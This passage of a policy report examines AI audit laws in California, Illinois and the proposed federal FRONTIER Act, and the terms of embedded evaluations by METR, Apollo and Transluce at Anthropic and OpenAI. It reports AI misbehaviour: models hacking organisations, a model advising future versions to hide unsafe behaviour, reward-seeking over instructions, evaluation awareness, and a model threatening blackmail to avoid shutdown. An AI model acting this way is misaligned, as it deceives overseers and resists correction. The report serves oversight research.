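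In September 2026, California passed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set rules for AI auditors but don't require developers to hire one. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to set the criteria for designating "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), which are auditors that have shown they can assess the risks of an AI system. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no company has to use an IVO. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its own methods and funding, but not on what it found at the companies it assessed.

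An earlier version of the bill would have given developers a stronger reason to take part. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify models. If someone sued over harm caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. The change removed the danger that companies would shop for the easiest certificate and use it as a legal shield, but it also leaves developers with few reasons besides reputation to volunteer.

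AB 1405 is more binding, but its requirements apply to auditors. From 2029, nobody may carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. METR's tests of a model's ability probably fall outside that definition, while a check on whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework may fall within it. Auditors can't review their own work or assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. Earlier versions of the bill in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) would also have barred an auditor from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only stops individuals from seeking or accepting a job there while the audit is under way, so an auditor can still hope to work there afterwards.

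Industry associations including TechCA opposed AB 1405, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*. The state agency estimated that the 2025 version of the bill would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards audit requirements and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

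### The federal bill and the White House Accord

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed American proposal. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its two requirements for outside review depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

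A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework, much as in Illinois. A very large one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire an IVO. The IVO would need a licence from the Commerce Department and would assess whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards were good enough, including for models the company uses only internally.

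Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 and promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. President Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

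| Text | Is outside review required? | Who chooses and pays? | What must the evaluator see? | Who receives the report? | What follows a bad one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Only if the Commission decides to evaluate | The Commission chooses | The model, and source code on request | The Commission | Orders to reduce the risk or withdraw the model |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | Company | "Appropriate" access and information | AI Office, within limits of confidentiality | Company must weigh it; the Commission can step in |
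| California SB 53 | No | Company, if it wants one | Company decides | Public learns how far outsiders took part | Nothing specific |
| California SB 813 | No | Company chooses and may pay; state designates | Company decides | Not specified | It can count as evidence in court |
| California AB 1405 | No | Company; auditor must register | No right of access, but gaps go in the report | Company | Nothing specific |
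| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Company | Access that the Act provides for the audit | Company, then state and public in redacted form | Possible penalties for breaking the framework |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Company, if it wants one | Company decides | Public learns of outside involvement | Nothing specific |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit (bill) | Yes, for large developers | Company | All records, staff and systems reasonably needed | Company, then government and public | Penalties of up to $1 million a day |
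| FRONTIER Act, licensed IVO (bill) | Yes, for very large developers | Company, from licensed IVOs | The same, without redactions | Government and company together | Publication; an emergency order if danger is imminent |
| White House Accord | Promised, not required | No legal rule | No legal right of access | No legal duty to report | No legal penalty |

### Disclosing outside tests or undergoing them

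A duty to disclose costs little and works quickly, because developers don't have to wait for the state to approve evaluators. It also lets the press compare companies. But the duty has an effect only if somebody cares what developers disclose. A developer under SB 53 could report that SecureBio had examined its model, and a reader might not learn that SecureBio had four days to do it. The law also gives SecureBio no way to insist on more time.

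Illinois tries to solve this by requiring the review itself, so a developer can no longer decline to have an auditor, though it still chooses which one. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this requirement as part of a wider shift towards verification. The FRONTIER Act combines the two duties. Its transparency rules would also forbid a developer from knowingly giving a false impression of how it used outside assessors, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

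Who receives the report first may matter as much as whether the review is compulsory. In Illinois, the auditor reports to the company, which then prepares the redacted version for the state. Under the federal bill, a licensed IVO would send its report to the government and the company at the same time. Officials could read the full text on request and challenge redactions in the public version. If a developer significantly limited what an IVO could see, the IVO would have to say so in the report. Under rules like these, several of the losses of information in earlier evaluations, such as OpenAI's cuts to the published excerpts from its agents' reasoning, would not have affected what officials read.

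The bill is less clear about whether officials would see the annual compliance audits in full. One clause gives them access to a redacted report, while another requires the developer to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Congress would need to settle which applies, because an official who sees only the redacted audit can't tell whether the company removed trade secrets or embarrassing findings.

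### Reviewing the company or the model

The Illinois audit checks whether a company follows its own framework. Such an audit might have found the gap in Anthropic's biological filters, which no test of the model itself would reveal. But a company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. The audit would also be unlikely to reveal that Astra carries out simulated supply-chain attacks in some situations, because finding that out requires running the model.

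The federal bill goes further and calls for an assessment of whether a very large developer's safeguards are adequate. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

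Whether a model's benefits justify its risks is a much harder question than evaluators usually answer. SecureBio can measure how well a model troubleshoots virology experiments, but it can't determine from this how much the model will benefit medicine, or what chance of mass death that benefit would justify. What chance is acceptable is as much a political question as a technical one. The Commerce Department could narrow it by setting minimum requirements for assessments, and probably should. Otherwise, two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence just because they value the benefits differently.

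An unfavorable assessment would also have less force than the bill's penalties suggest. A developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it had addressed or intended to address each recommended correction, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. The bill penalizes developers for failing to hire an IVO, grant access, reply or publish, but not for rejecting a correction. It does tell the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. For less serious findings, much would depend on the Commerce Department's rules, which have not been written yet.

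### The case for licensing

Under every American text in the table, a company that uses an outside evaluator picks its own. Only Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets a public authority choose the evaluator. Licensing is a compromise in which the government decides which evaluators are qualified and the company hires one of them.

The main argument for licensing evaluators is that a company shouldn't be able to choose a friendly or incompetent reviewer. Under the federal bill, an applicant to become an independent verification organisation (IVO) would have to show its independence from the AI industry, disclose its funding and explain its methods. The government could revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, but the IVO could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.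 These rules would give an IVO a reason to resist a client that a pledge of independence alone doesn't provide.

It could also make IVOs overcautious. An IVO worried about losing its licence might list every conceivable weakness so that it could later claim to have warned about the one that mattered. Officials would then have to find the serious warnings in a long report. The bill protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, so losing the licence would be an IVO's main risk.

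Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, base their case for the bill on the hacking incidents of that summer. They argue that the public knew about the incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is truer of Anthropic than of OpenAI. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations months before anyone noticed, whereas Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity before it learned that OpenAI was involved. Freedman and Hadfield's wider point still holds, because a victim can report a break-in but can't see the training or testing that led to it.

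They also think that licensing would create a market. If large developers had to buy verification, engineers could build careers in it, and insurers would have an independent basis for pricing AI risks. Freedman has an interest in this argument, since the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names his organisation, Fathom, as the source of a state bill that also uses IVOs. Their comparison with aircraft and drugs is too generous. A drug company can't sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, whereas the federal bill's verification rules don't require an IVO's approval before release.

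Licensing may still reduce capture, in which evaluators become too sympathetic to the companies they examine. The policy writer Anton Leicht accepts that familiarity makes evaluators less adversarial, but thinks the problem is worse when developers can choose whether to be evaluated. An evaluator with an official mandate is freer to displease the developer it examines. Leicht adds that the government would have to supervise the evaluators, and that nobody has fully solved the problem of their shared blind spots.

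### Scarce expertise, checklists and delay

The shortage of evaluators is the most practical objection to licensing. Leicht considers METR the closest thing to a complete embedded evaluator and incident investigator, with Apollo Research catching up. He says the field isn't quite an ecosystem yet. A strict independence test could exclude some of the few people who know how to do the work, since many have worked for or with developers, but a loose test would license everyone and add little. The federal bill allows IVOs to subcontract to specialists, which would help small groups such as SecureBio take part. It also calls for an annual report to Congress on how many IVOs exist and whether they can meet demand.

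Another of its conditions is that every element of an applicant's plan must be adequate "to ensure" that the models the applicant assesses reach acceptable levels of safety. AISI says the science can't yet support certifying a system as safe, so having to promise this could put off honest, careful applicants but not less careful ones.

Leicht doesn't think the government should do the work itself. He believes it lacks the people, and that a team built inside one department could become useless if another won control of AI policy. He also thinks officials stationed inside private companies would be too intrusive. Any department could use outside organisations, which already have working relationships with the developers' safety teams. The first two reasons apply more to America in 2026 than to state evaluators in general. Britain's AISI has recruited the staff and tested unreleased models,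 although with the developers' consent.

A second objection is that official standards turn into checklists. A list of required tests would soon be out of date, and developers could train their models to pass it. AB 1405 shows how this might happen. It requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and it treats licensed accountants as meeting its main reporting and independence rules if they follow their own profession's rules. Relying on established standards is sensible for checking whether a company keeps proper records, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a model hides its intentions, a question for which Apollo Research has had to keep inventing new tests.

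Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation answers that licensing avoids this, because the federal bill leaves detailed technical standards out of the law and lets IVOs judge each company's framework. Under the bill, applicants would have to explain how they will keep their methods current, and an IVO could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. But the department would set minimum requirements for assessments, and an IVO short of time or money might meet only those.

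Industry critics complained that an earlier draft of the federal bill had an "aggressive auditing regime" and required too much data-sharing, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, one of the bill's sponsors responds that its spending thresholds spare smaller firms. According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill would also override state laws that impose new duties on developers for transparency, auditing and incident reports. Illinois could therefore lose its audits, possibly before the first one takes place.

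The federal bill largely avoids delaying product releases, because its compulsory assessments continue in the background. The wait before the reviews begin is a more serious delay. If the bill had become law on 1 January 2027, the department would have had until the end of June to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would then have had a year to hire an IVO, counted from the licensing of the first one with room for a client. That deadline would have fallen in June 2028 at the earliest, and the first report might not have arrived until that December. If no IVO with room for a client had won a licence, the duty to hire one would never have begun.

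For this reason Leicht proposed in September that the White House tell developers to admit outside evaluators and let officials send them in after an incident. He prefers legislation and calls this approach objectionable because it gives the executive so much discretion, but he doubted that Congress would act in time. The accord followed within weeks. It is weaker than what he wanted. He had in mind evaluators whom officials could direct and question, and who could call someone in government with the power to intervene.

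## What may evaluators inside AI companies see and publish?

The White House Accord gives evaluators no legal right of access, so they can assess an AI company from the inside only on terms the company has accepted. Most of these terms date from the autumn of 2026. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that developers bring outside evaluators into their offices, and Anthropic pledged to give them the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same on 12 September, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. By December the two companies had turned these pledges into quite different agreements.

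### What a test before release comes too late to find

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only a model's final checkpoint, the last copy saved during training, shortly before the model's public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch some of the worst risks. Developers often use their models internally long before release, and during that time a misaligned model could start a rogue deployment or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo says the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so testing a final checkpoint could not have caught it.

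Training can also produce warning signs that a finished model may not show. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI on another warning sign. As reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what their grader preferred over what users or OpenAI's leaders had asked for. An evaluator can see this trend only by comparing checkpoints. Testing the last checkpoint alone might show that the model gives too much weight to its grader's preferences, but not that training was making this worse.

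Some risks depend less on the model than on the company's practices, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to a warning. The gap in Anthropic's biological filters was one such risk. Apollo's remaining argument is that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes tests run just before a release harder to trust. Logs of a model's ordinary work inside the company partly avoid this problem, because the model has less reason to think it is being tested.

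An embedded evaluator can ask for those logs, the checkpoints and the people who know what happened, but may still look in the wrong place. To catch the Hugging Face attack in progress, someone inside OpenAI would have had to be following that particular hacking test, or a monitor that covered it. A more dependable benefit is that the evaluator already knows the company's systems when something goes wrong and can ask for the right data sooner. Incomplete data delayed the Hugging Face investigation.

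### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published the day after the accord, proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims and then report to the public. Apollo adapted many of the principles from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries and calls the principles a minimal starting point. It warns that embedding might achieve little if evaluators had too little access or too few resources, or if their findings had little influence on development decisions.

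A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) applied this approach to subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and control mechanisms. It set out four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently to continue safely. OpenAI adopted the claims, with some changes of wording, for its pilot with Apollo in November.

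| Apollo's claim in October | OpenAI's version in November | Evidence that could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | The same | Rewards or training data that favoured subversion |
| Strong tests suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion | Strong tests do not elicit subversion | A test in which the model attempts it |
| The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment | Models have not attempted it during internal use | A single attempt in the logs |
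| Subversive reasoning would be detected | Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | A case that readers or monitors miss |

Two of the changes could matter. First, a model that behaves well because it recognises every test would satisfy OpenAI's version of the second claim but not Apollo's. Second, reasoning can be detectable even if no monitor reads it. But the changes may just be imprecise wording, because Apollo used similar wording when it announced the pilot, and OpenAI also wants Apollo to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect subversion. Apollo will need to state in its reports which version it tested.

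Agreeing on the claims in advance makes it harder for a developer to argue afterwards that a bad result was irrelevant. It also doesn't leave the choice of argument to the developer, as a review of a risk report does. Apollo wrote its claims to apply to every developer, so one company's results could eventually be compared with another's.

The third claim is the hardest to verify, and it depends on the fourth. Suppose an evaluator reads n randomly chosen logs of internal use and finds no subversion, and suppose the evaluator would recognise a share d of real cases. At 95% confidence, the highest rate of subversion that fits this result is about:

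3 / (n × d)

With 10,000 logs and an evaluator who would recognise half the cases, the limit is 0.06%, so ten million such logs could still contain 6,000 attempts. If the evaluator would recognise almost none of the cases, a clean sample is almost no evidence for the claim. Sampling cannot prove that something never happened, although a single log can refute the claim. The company's automated monitors can cover far more logs than a person can, so an evaluator also needs to test how much the monitors miss.

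### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic was also encouraging its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. These conversations may be as valuable as the system access, because staff can volunteer problems that METR didn't know to ask about.

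METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up the right to veto them. The company can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. METR had wanted an agreement without a veto since its spring review of the company's argument about automated research.

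The agreement makes exceptions for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, but accounts differ on how these exceptions work. Reuters reported that all three would remain off limits to METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* listed them as things Anthropic could redact, but included only "certain" details of the architecture. METR can still draw conclusions from material it can see but not publish. If it can't see the material at all, the architecture is probably the most serious gap, because a new architecture could let models do hard tasks without reasoning in words, which would make them harder to monitor. METR could test for such a change from the outside, but it would have to infer the change from its effects.

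Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison weakens the company's case. Large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. Krell expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the incident reports, training records and test results that an employee can see.

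Krell is right that six people can't audit a whole AI company, but they can find something important without reading everything. Earlier in the year, a single METR researcher defeated Anthropic's monitors. Krell's objection matters more for interpreting a clean report, since readers would need to know which areas METR had covered. Another weakness in the comparison with banks is that a bank examiner works for the regulator, whereas Anthropic chose METR.

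### The lower tiers

METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, which differ in both access and publication rights.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | What a narrowly scoped investigation needs | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

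SecureBio is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. If SecureBio found another gap like the one in the biological filters, it would need Anthropic's permission to tell the public, while METR could publish the same finding without asking.

A biosecurity review needs care because a detailed account of what a model knows about pathogens could help someone misuse the model. But redaction would deal with that danger, so a right to block the whole review goes further than necessary. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights once the review is finished. Anthropic's other partnerships, including one with Faculty, which it pays, are also at an early stage and come with more limited rights than METR's. Hugging Face was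 among the other organisations in talks with Anthropic.

### Bargaining over publication

These terms followed difficult negotiations. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they worried that the findings could leak trade secrets. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open during negotiations, and the terms it announced the next day include much of what METR wanted.

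The companies' concern has some basis. Another person, who knew of past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Apollo's claim about training is an example. To find out whether training rewarded subversion, an evaluator has to examine how the developer rewards its models, which a rival would also like to know. The concern is more concrete when an evaluator works for several developers. METR, for example, has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

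OpenAI had tried stricter terms over the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its internal system for monitoring AI agents, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so, so readers couldn't tell whether anything was missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

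### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements allow more openness about what the company withholds. They also divide the work among four organisations, each with its own assignment and terms.

Apollo Research is to send six people to OpenAI for four months. For the first stage of the assessment, OpenAI promised access to selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones, along with relevant training data, records of changes made during training, and behaviour its monitors had flagged. Apollo can also query intermediate checkpoints and see reinforcement learning results, with the rewards and the available reasoning. Access is limited to particular claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because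 it is unfavourable. Apollo plans one report on what training rewarded and another on evaluations, internal deployment and whether subversive reasoning would be detectable.

METR's main assignment is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, monitoring records and transcripts from that run, and it sets its own priorities within agreed limits. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed in October, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out. METR had said evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR assess its monitors.

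Transluce was due to start its six weeks in early December. Its staff can test a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can review selected alignment evaluations, safety documents and many transcripts. They can request more, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI declined, which would give outsiders an unusually specific record of how a developer limited access. OpenAI had to approve the staff Transluce sent, and could screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

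Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This weakens the case for embedding, because risks from internal use are a main reason for having evaluators inside the company. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, and Transluce can also take disagreements about access or redactions to the committee. The committee could act on a serious finding about an internal model, but the public might never learn of the finding.

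Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor training runs and help fix undesired behaviour. The work mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to technical help than to an outside check. Mowshowitz thought it looked like contract work.

The three agreements with the most detailed public terms compare as follows.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and Transluce |
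|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about subversion | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |
| Access | Roughly that of a risk assessment team | Agreed models, records and periods | A handful of models, selected evaluations and transcripts |
| Main exclusions | Customer data, privileged information, architecture | What OpenAI considers infeasible, insecure or valuable to rivals | Anything OpenAI has not approved |
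| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share | Approved employees | Approved researchers |
| Developer's veto over the report | No | No | No, but no results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrow categories | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What evaluators can disclose about redactions | Whether they think a redaction is justified | How redactions affect the conclusions | Whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

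No developer in the table can stop a report altogether. But OpenAI can redact a wider range of material than Anthropic, including evidence that supports Apollo's conclusions. Apollo can explain how much the redactions matter, and OpenAI can't ask for one simply because a finding is unfavourable. In practice, it may be hard to tell whether OpenAI wants a redaction to protect confidential information or to avoid an unfavourable finding, because the details of a serious failure in training would usually be confidential too.

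### What employees may tell an evaluator

The companies differ most in their rules on conversations. At OpenAI, Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest names. Formal conversations must go on record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). If someone not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

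Apollo also can't publish information based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor failed for a week during training. If the monitoring records show the failure, Apollo can report it, subject to redactions. If the failure happened outside the agreed period, Apollo may have no records to check and would need OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

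The attestation rule is easier to defend than the approved list. Employees can be mistaken, and a formal company statement is stronger evidence than an engineer's recollection. It also commits OpenAI to an account that later evidence could contradict. But the approved list affects what evaluators learn. An employee with something worrying to report would have to do so with the company's knowledge, and many would presumably choose not to. The private interviews that METR had asked for would let evaluators check a company's account against its staff's, as METR tried to do in its 2025 review of Anthropic.

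### The promise of employee-like access

Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a report from NPR, that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the organisations seemed really able to talk to employees. None of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message one another. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently dismissed from its safety staff, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called Altman's wording an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly.

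Mother Jones argues more broadly that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI decide so much of what the evaluators examine, or set different terms for each of them. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the lawsuit gives little reason to doubt its factual points about access, which mostly rest on OpenAI's and the evaluators' own announcements.

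OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list and ask the company for statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads assurance at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive models and tools, chosen because they matter most for the safety claims under review. OpenAI presented the pilots as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, which are less than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge.

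The claim that the access is deep is credible, because few outsiders have ever seen checkpoints and rewards from a developer's largest training run. But evaluators still have less access than employees, who can talk to colleagues without getting each name approved and follow a problem into another team's work. A company could fairly exclude secrets that most of its own staff can't see. Mowshowitz's reading seems the fairest. He welcomed the pilots as valuable, voluntary work by OpenAI with credible partners, but insisted that they didn't meet Altman's commitment.

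Trade secrets justify some of the gap. They are a good reason to keep evaluators on company devices, exclude a few categories of information and check reports before publication. They are a weaker reason for the list of approved employees, because talking to another engineer adds little risk once an evaluator has seen training data and rewards. Anthropic has similar secrets and competes in the same market, yet it encourages staff to talk to METR. The comparison isn't perfect, since the agreement was new and a leak could lead Anthropic to tighten it.

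### One part of one model's training

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI was interpreting the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, as well as contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. Infobae, relaying TechCrunch, reported that neither side had publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused.

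The two accounts may be compatible. The largest reinforcement learning run is still only one part of one model's training, and Chen was describing initial access. OpenAI's November announcement also listed only what Apollo would receive for the first stage. If Apollo gets more for the second stage, the dispute may turn out to be mostly about timing.

If it doesn't, Apollo will have trouble assessing most of its four claims. Evidence from one run could show that training rewarded subversion, but a clean result wouldn't cover the rest of the model's training. It would also be of little help in determining whether models had attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them for ordinary work. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was insufficient for what Apollo had to assess, and that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Outside experts told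 TechCrunch that the limits prevented Apollo from judging credibly whether OpenAI's systems follow their creators' aims.

Apollo's terms allow it to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion and to explain why. Infobae found no publication date for Apollo's final report, and Transluce's six weeks run until about mid-January 2027. The summary of the summer's monitoring review was already public, but that review was done under the stricter terms, which barred evaluators from disclosing redactions. Boise State Public Radio mentioned a recent report on how Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development significantly, but didn't name its author. The Apollo and Transluce reports will be an early test of whether evaluators' right to explain what a developer withheld helps readers much when they can't see the material themselves.

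## What makes an evaluator believable, and what damages its standing?

Apollo and Transluce can tell readers that OpenAI withheld something, but readers still have to decide how far to trust conclusions whose evidence they can't inspect. In *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003), Cash, Clark and colleagues studied a similar problem in fields such as water management, farming and climate forecasting. They found that scientific advice was more likely to influence decisions if the people involved saw it as credible, salient and legitimate. Credible advice has adequate evidence and sound arguments. Salient advice is relevant to a decision somebody has to make. Legitimate advice comes from a fair process that respects opposing views and interests.

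One of the co-authors was David Guston, whose idea of boundary organisations fits AISI fairly well. The paper is based on case studies, so it couldn't measure how much each test matters. All three tests also concern people's perceptions, so an evaluator may do unbiased work and still fail the third because a senator or a rival developer suspects bias.

### How the three tests conflict

Cash and colleagues warned that when an adviser tries to do better on one criterion, it often does worse on another. The simplest example in AI is time. An evaluator that takes 20 business days will usually have better evidence, but the developer may already have released the model. SecureBio had four days with Astra, so it finished before the release but with somewhat weaker evidence. METR candidly published three incompatible time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and endorsed none of them, but an official would have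 found a single number easier to use.

Evaluators can also gain attention but lose credibility. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave several models access to the emails of a fictional user who was having an affair and planned to shut them down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the result made headlines and came up in Congress, but most coverage failed to emphasise that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had repeatedly closed off the model's other options. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, defended the design as a way to educate people about the risks.

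That July, researchers at AISI criticised such tests for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and inviting exaggerated interpretations. They compared the field to research in the 1970s that had read too much into chimpanzees' use of sign language. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited the criticism as proof that the method was flawed and designed to grab headlines. AISI's paper was good for the science, but in the short term it made even careful scheming tests easier to dismiss. Evaluators are often frank about the limits of their tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results reveal much beyond a test's particular settings.

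Fairness is harder to judge because the parties disagree about what it requires. Tom's Guide reported that METR let Anthropic review and edit the summary of METR's Opus 5.5 evaluation, then approved the final text itself. A developer would probably consider this a fair chance to correct mistakes, but to a critic it looks like the company under examination is helping to write the findings. Both have a point, and because METR disclosed the arrangement, readers can at least judge it for themselves.

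### Who pays for the work

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment from developers. It tested Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement and says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives. Developers do give it free model access and free computing credits, which save it money, though no nonprofit could buy early access to an unreleased model.

Money is probably no longer METR's main reason to need a developer's goodwill. In August 2026, METR announced that it had received about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). The figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. Still, METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff that autumn, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers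 despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

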